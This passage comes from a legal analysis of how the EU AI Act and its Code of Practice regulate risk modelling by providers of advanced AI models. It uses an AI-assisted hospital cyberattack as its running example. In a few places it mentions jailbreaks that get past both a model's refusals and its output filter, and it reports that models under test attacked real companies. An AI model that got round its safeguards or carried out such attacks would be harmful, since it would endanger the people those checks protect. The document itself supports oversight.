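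This matters most for companies that have not signed the Code. Like signatories, they must test their models' hacking skills with tools that reflect the state of the art. But when they trace how those skills could harm hospital patients, the Act requires only that they assess the risk. They must still show the Commission that their alternative means of compliance are adequate, and an essay that ends by rating the risk "moderate" might not be enough. They could, however, argue that a simple list of steps is adequate without having to show that it is state of the art.

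Signatories can make a similar argument. Under Article 55(2), following the Code is a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A signatory whose modelling falls short of Measure 3.3 can't rely on the Code for that point. It could still try to show that it has met Article 55(1)(b) in another way, although having broken its commitment would put it in an awkward position.

The Act gives the demanding reading some indirect support. The recital on proportionality cites Article 56(2)(d), on what codes of practice should cover. Under that provision, measures should be proportionate, but the drafters of codes should also consider the possible ways in which risks may emerge and materialise, so the idea of pathways has a basis in the Act.

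### State of the art without a settled method

A company might object that it cannot use the state of the art if experts disagree about what it is. The German Federal Constitutional Court dealt with this objection in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), in which a farm owner challenged the licence of a fast breeder reactor less than a mile away. German law allowed such a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria.

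The Constitutional Court disagreed, and distinguished three standards that a law can use:

| Standard | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | Authorities can simply find out what most practising technicians think, but the rules lag behind new technology |
| State of the art | A method needs neither general recognition nor confirmation in practice, so authorities have more trouble establishing the facts |
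| Existing scientific knowledge | The law has to keep up with science even more closely |

The Code's "best practice" resembles the standard in the top row, with AI companies in place of technicians. Its "state of the art" resembles the standard in the middle row, although the words "forefront of relevant research" bring it closer to the bottom one. On this approach, the duty applies even without an agreed method for AI, because the Code does not require general agreement. The EU's rule for medical devices, by contrast, refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art.

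The court deliberately accepted the resulting uncertainty. It reasoned that rigid rules, even if anyone could write them, would hold back both technology and protection. It also acknowledged that open terms leave authorities and courts to settle what the legislature has not. German courts later limited their own role in this. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a legal brief published by a doctors' group that opposes nuclear power, says a 1985 ruling on the Wyhl nuclear plant held that courts should not replace the executive's assessment of disputed scientific questions with their own. EU courts don't have to follow German ones, but if they took a similar approach, a company would find it hard to overturn a well-reasoned view of the AI Office.

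Data protection law applies the phrase "state of the art" less strictly. Under Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation chooses security measures by considering the state of the art along with their cost, the kind of data it handles and the risk to people. A small clinic may therefore justify a cheaper system than the most advanced one. Measure 3.3 makes the state of the art a minimum and does not mention cost. The recital on proportionality may restore some of that flexibility, but mostly over how much detail a company documents.

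In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95, the European Court of Justice also considered how much a company is supposed to know. The case concerned the rule that producers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. A producer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The court held that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced, regardless of industry practice or what the producer knew. However, the knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation. The court did not explain what makes knowledge accessible. *Commission v UK*, a case summary by the legal institute BIICL, points out that the court left that question to national courts.

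The case is about discovering defects, not choosing methods, so it applies to the Code only by analogy, but it suggests sensible limits. A signatory could not excuse itself on the grounds that no other AI company accounts for shared causes of failure in its risk models, or that its own staff had never read the research. It would not have to match a rival's unpublished method. SaferAI's six-step method for modelling cyber risk is public, so any signatory can be expected to know about it, though not necessarily to adopt it.

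Under the Code's definition, the state of the art always lies beyond best practice. Taken literally, this means that the best existing method would no longer qualify once every signatory had adopted it, so they would all fail to meet the standard. A court would probably avoid this result by accepting that a method can be both common and at the forefront until somebody develops a better one.

### Whether one paper can set the state of the art

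Jan and Charbel, who encourage researchers to work on risk modelling, claim that the Code "in theory" requires companies to use a researcher's paper if it improves the state of the art. This claim has some support, since neither the Code's definition nor the *Kalkar* decision requires general recognition.

A paper that proposes a new method usually doesn't change what signatories must do. Measure 3.3 requires "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", and the plural suggests that they don't have to use the single best one. If three defensible methods are at the forefront, a fourth gives signatories another option. It would bind them only if it were clearly better for the risk in question, which publication alone can't establish. The preprint that put the chance of losing control of advanced AI at 12.8% was new, public and fully quantified, but its formulas contained mistakes that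 a signatory would have repeated by using them.

A paper can have more force if it shows that an existing method is wrong. Suppose researchers publish a test in which a single jailbreak usually gets past both a model's refusals and its output filter. A signatory that multiplies the two failure rates as if they were independent would then be relying on an assumption that accessible research contradicts. It wouldn't have to adopt any particular method, but it would have to correct the calculation or explain why the finding doesn't apply to its model.

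Published risk models can also matter for the information they contain. The Code suggests literature reviews as one way to research a risk, and a signatory's modelling has to take account of the findings. If a published model of cyberattacks on hospitals includes a route through stolen passwords, a signatory that has read it needs a reason to leave that route out of its own modelling, whatever method it uses.

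The rules on updating a Model Report fit this distinction. Measure 7.6 gives better methods of *model evaluation* as an example of a reason to update, but does not mention better methods of risk modelling. A new risk-modelling technique would therefore not require an immediate update unless it gave reason to think the old assessment was materially inaccurate. Otherwise the signatory could wait for its next full assessment, or for the review of its safety framework required at least every 12 months.

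Jan and Charbel also propose workshops and expert surveys to build agreement on which methods are best. This is a more realistic way to influence companies, because the AI Office could defend a demand based on the considered view of many independent experts much more easily than one based on a single preprint.

### Four submissions

Four hypothetical signatories have assessed the hospital attack, and each gives the AI Office its Model Report and, on request, its records. All four have competent specialists and good test results, and they differ only in how they model the risk.

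| Submission | Permissive reading | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prose only | Passes if the company followed a structured process and the text names a route to harm | Fails, because it mentions a pathway without specifying it |
| Prose with listed steps | Passes | Doubtful, because it specifies a pathway but may be no better than best practice |
| Bow-tie without numbers | Passes | Passes if it shows how causes combine and the company justifies leaving out numbers |
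| Quantified model | Passes if it shows the pathway | Passes if the company can also defend the figures and the links between steps |

At its best, a prose-only submission is ten thoughtful pages by people who know how criminal groups work. It could provide everything that Measure 3.4 requires, but a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the conclusion depends on, for example, the hospital's backups. In that case it falls short of the *definition* of risk modelling, and a reviewer can reject it without deciding what the state of the art is. The Code's opening recital sensibly allows that a less advanced method may be enough if it conclusively rules the risk out. A page of prose might do that for a model that demonstrably can't help at any step, but not for one whose risk the company itself calls moderate.

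Whether prose with listed steps counts as state of the art depends largely on what the list contains. Six headings from "A group decides to attack" to "Patients come to harm" specify a pathway in form, but any competent company could write them in ten minutes, and it would be hard to call the result the forefront of research. The company has a much better case if each step comes with its assumption, the evidence for it and the barriers that might stop the attack. It should also state which steps tend to succeed or fail together, and which routes it has not examined. Published research has identified the omission of each of these as a common weakness of risk models, so including them is a reasonable test of whether a qualitative method is state of the art.

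A bow-tie diagram without probabilities shows more than a list if it has AND and OR gates, but less than the fuller list if it lacks gates, evidence or assumptions. Being a diagram therefore does not automatically mean it meets a higher standard. Although the technique is decades old, the company can still be at the forefront in how it adapts it to AI. The company's record under Measure 10.1 should explain why it chose a bow-tie and why it did not estimate probabilities.

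**A quantified model.** A quantified risk model can also fail. Suppose a company asks a panel how many extra attacks on hospitals its AI model will cause each year, fits a curve to the answers and reports a median of 1.7. This may be a good estimate for Measure 3.4, but it fails Measure 3.3 because it contains no pathway. A detailed risk model also fails if it leaves out the company's latest cyber tests. A quantified model that avoids both mistakes has the strongest claim of the four to pass, on either reading.

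It is harder to argue that the Code *requires* a quantified model. Even SaferAI's team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures, and no experiment has shown that quantified models of AI risk are more accurate than careful qualitative ones. Measure 3.4 also accepts verbal estimates, so the drafters probably did not intend Measure 3.3 to require probabilities.

A list of steps can therefore most plausibly meet the Code's standard, but a bare list or an unstructured narrative cannot. A signatory meets the standard if it sets out the steps, dependencies, assumptions and evidence separately, addresses the known faults of its method and can justify its choice. It can set these elements out in a table, a diagram or numbered paragraphs.

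That line may be in a different place for each risk, because Measure 3.3 applies to each systemic risk separately. For cyber offence, analysts have incident data and published quantitative models, so a signatory that gives only a qualitative description has much to explain in its records. For harmful manipulation, analysts have much less of both, so a carefully documented qualitative pathway may be the state of the art. If a trial showed that quantified models predicted ordinary ransomware losses better than experts' unaided judgement, the standard for cyber offence would rise without any change to the Code.

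## What the AI Office can enforce

Suppose the AI Office concludes that a company's ten-page essay on the hospital attack doesn't specify a pathway, and the company refuses to improve it. The AI Office can't fine the company for breaking the Code, because the Code is voluntary. It would have to show that the company broke the AI Act, which contains much less detail about risk models.

### From the Code to Article 55

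The binding duty is in Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 55(2), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only compliance with such a standard gives a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that the authorities treat the company as compliant unless somebody proves otherwise. Some commentators say that following the Code also gives this presumption, but the text doesn't support that reading. Following the Code is good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can weigh it against other evidence.

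Non-signatories could most simply show that their own methods are adequate by comparing them with the Code's, measure by measure. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models in place. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no changes in the articles on information requests, evaluations and fines. According to an online edition of *Article 56*, the Omnibus did reword that article, which covers codes of practice.

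### Questions and tests

*Article 91* of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand the documents a provider has drawn up under the Act and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The AI Office can therefore obtain the risk model, even though the Model Report does not have to include it. Each request must state its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines.

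The wording is broad enough to cover follow-up questions about what "moderate" means, but a company can supply only the information it has. If it never considered how long an outage would last, it can comply with the request by saying so, though it would then be admitting in writing that it skipped a step.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the AI model if the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office. The Office must first consult the Board, which represents the member states.

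Risk modelling that lacks detail does not always justify testing the AI model. If the company hands over all its risk modelling and this consists of a single essay, the AI Office already has enough information to judge the modelling. A test makes more sense when, for example, the company claims without good evidence that its model can't help novices break into a hospital's network.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows evaluators to receive the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts those experts had with providers in the previous 12 months.

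A test like this could correct the estimate for one step, such as getting into the network. It would not show how quickly hospitals restore their systems, so the AI Office would still need an analysis of the later steps, either the company's or its own.

### A gap in the power to order changes

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure. It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and appointing an EU representative. It can ask for mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

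That list omits Article 55, so the text is narrower than Christoph's description of a power covering a provider's obligations in general. Nothing in it plainly lets the Commission order a company to redo its risk model. The Commission could argue that better modelling is a mitigation measure, but it would need to evaluate the AI model first, and a risk model doesn't stop an attack by itself. A recital reproduced by Springlex, an online edition of the Act, says more broadly that the obligations should be enforceable through requests for measures. A court might give the recital some weight, but a recital can't add Article 55 to the list.

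Withdrawal has no such condition beyond the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Taking a model off the market because its provider described a risk vaguely would be hard to defend. The case for withdrawal would be much stronger if tests showed that novices easily get past the safeguards and the provider had not analysed what those novices could do next.

A negotiated solution avoids the gap. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the company, and if the company offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. For example, the company might promise to set out every step of the hospital pathway and have outsiders check it before the next release. If the company broke that promise, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

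The implementing regulation also allows the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the company has infringed the Act, but there must also be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A missing analysis could contribute to the finding of infringement but wouldn't by itself make the matter urgent. The company would probably also challenge the Commission's power to impose interim measures. The Act's articles on requests, measures and fines don't mention them, and authorise the Commission to lay down only "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and proceedings.

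### Fines

The missing reference to Article 55 limits what the Commission can order providers to do, but not its power to fine them. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the relevant provisions of the Act. It can also fine a provider that ignores or misleadingly answers a request for information, fails to carry out a requested measure, or denies evaluators access.

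The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four breaches, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% for failing to provide information or access.

When setting a fine, the Commission considers how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. It must also take account of commitments under the Code, though the Act doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A signatory could argue that signing should lower its fine, and the Commission could respond that the company knew what it had promised.

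Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The response is limited to 50 pages, not counting evidence. The Commission has five years to act from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if a court case suspends it. A company could therefore have to defend its 2026 risk model in 2035, so it has good reason to keep dated records.

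A false statement is probably easier to punish than a poor method. If a company says it tested the filter now in use, but its records show it tested the March version, the Commission only has to compare the dates. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a risk rating of "moderate" is much harder to prove false than a six-step table containing many claims. The AI Office can counter this by asking precise questions, because Article 101 also covers incomplete answers.

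Companies that are candid about risk may also face political consequences. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is reasonable up to a point, but if the AI Office treated every high risk estimate as an admission that the system is too dangerous to market, companies would learn to produce low estimates.

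### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The legal site Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

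Mätzler reports that each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for the AI *systems* the AI Office supervises, companies need not answer a simple request but risk a fine if they answer it wrongly. For AI *models*, Article 91 does not treat simple requests differently. It requires the provider to supply the information, and a provider that ignored the letter because of its title would risk a fine under Article 101.

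Borak quotes a Commission spokesman who put the number of companies at more than 30. In October, Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received questions.

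No public account lists risk modelling among the subjects of the questions sent to providers. Mondaq lists safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also received extra questions on Article 55, and these could well cover how they assess risk. The emphasis on security and external evaluations is understandable, because models under test attacked real companies over the summer.

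The requests come before any formal investigation, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). By early October, there were no reports that the Commission had opened proceedings against a model provider, ordered measures or imposed a fine under the new powers.

### How a company would defend a thin risk model

The company would first argue from legal certainty that it could not have been negligent in missing the state of the art if nobody has settled what that is. The *Kalkar* decision accepted open technical terms, but it was about whether to license a reactor. Punishing a company for past conduct calls for clearer warning in advance. The term "state of the art" also comes from the Code, while the Commission would have to prove a breach of Article 55(1)(b), which doesn't use it.

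The company would then ask which better method it should have used. Its lawyers could cite Jackson and colleagues, who see no consensus on this and, even for cyber risk, find gaps in the most mature framework, FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). FAIR estimates how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the losses are. It and similar frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable abilities, and don't account for an AI system that attacks by itself.

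This defence works against a demand for a particular kind of probability estimate. It is much weaker against a demand to list what has to go wrong before a patient comes to harm, because any competent company can do that. The Commission's best cases would be ones in which it needs no rival method at all:

- The company has no analysis of loss of control, even though it promised to assess that risk.
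- It left its own latest hacking tests out of the estimate.
- It multiplied the failure rates of two safeguards as if they were independent, although its own testers had found a prompt that defeats both.

Finally, the company could go to court. The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. On complex technical questions, EU courts have usually left the Commission some discretion, while checking that its facts are accurate and its reasoning is coherent. The court would probably uphold a finding that the company ignored its own test results, but it might reject a finding that the company should have chosen a Bayesian network over a bow-tie, especially if the company brought respectable experts who disagreed.

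### Building a standard to enforce

The AI Office can make later cases easier by explaining now what it expects. Virkkunen said it sent companies guidance on how to carry out external evaluations with the August requests. In similar guidance on risk modelling, the AI Office might say, for example, that it expects each step to have its own assumption and evidence. The guidance wouldn't be binding, but a company that had received it could no longer claim it had no warning.

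The Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets the companies that have signed the Code, is an obvious place to discuss a draft. But agreement there would establish only best practice, not the state of the art, and the companies have an incentive to favour a standard they already meet.

The Scientific Panel is better placed to do that. It has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a further selection procedure. If the panel published an opinion on which omissions make a risk model inadequate, that would also help answer the company's question about better methods.

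A harmonised standard would change the most, because it would give the AI Office and companies a text to compare a risk model with. None appears to exist yet for systemic risk, so companies still rely on the Code. However, if a harmonised standard accepted a bare list of steps as a risk model, companies that followed it would keep the presumption of conformity even after research had advanced. A standard for records (which assumptions to state, which evidence to cite) would stay current longer than one that prescribed a diagram or a formula.

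The AI Office is also buying outside expertise. Its tender for technical help with AI safety includes a lot of work on evaluating AI agents, according to the European Commission. These evaluations would help the Office check what a model can do. To judge a company's account of a hospital attack, it would also need contractors who build their own risk models, so it could see which routes the company had left out.

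### Forty people

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. This expertise suits the hospital case better than biological weapons or harmful manipulation.

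If about 10 companies each have one advanced model and assess only the four specified risks, they produce 40 risk models, or roughly one per member of the unit. The unit might manage that if it did nothing else, but it also has to handle incidents, evaluations and new releases. Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced and cites the organisation Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He also points out that few independent experts are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models.

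The Omnibus adds to the AI Office's workload by making it the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. According to Mondaq, the office also gains the power to inspect premises and interview people when it investigates those systems, which Articles 91 to 93 don't provide for when it investigates a model.

The AI Office can rely on others for some of the searching. It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with providers, and another for businesses that build on their models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An employee could use the first channel to report that the chief executive telephoned the release committee, even if nobody would record the call in the company's own analysis.

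### Follow-up questions or sanctions

People who think the AI Office can enforce structure don't expect it to do so mainly through fines. The European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice", and plans to use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough. In the hospital case, a few questions might be sufficient:

1. Which steps have to succeed before a patient comes to harm?
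2. What evidence do you have for each, and when did you collect it?
3. Which of your safeguards could fail for the same reason?
4. Which of these answers would have to change before you rated the risk unacceptable?

A company that answers all four questions has produced most of a structured risk model, whatever it originally submitted. It also knows it will face the same questions about its next model, so it saves time by preparing the answers before release.

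A company may write the table after the questions arrive, to justify a decision it has already made, so the AI Office should ask for records from before the release as well as an explanation. A company may also keep answering questions with plausible explanations until the AI Office has to accept them or open a case. If the AI Office can win only against companies that ignored a whole risk or misled it, other companies have little reason to fear further questions.

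The sceptics are probably right about fines, at least until there is guidance or a standard, but they underestimate the effect of detailed questions. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against several large companies under that law and fined none of them in the first year, but he argues that platforms took it more seriously once they had to answer detailed questions about specific failures. He also notes that the team behind those cases was larger and had years of experience in competition law. An AI Office with 40 safety staff could question a few companies that closely on one or two risks each, so it would do well to start with cyber offence, where its staff know the subject and can check the answers against incident records.
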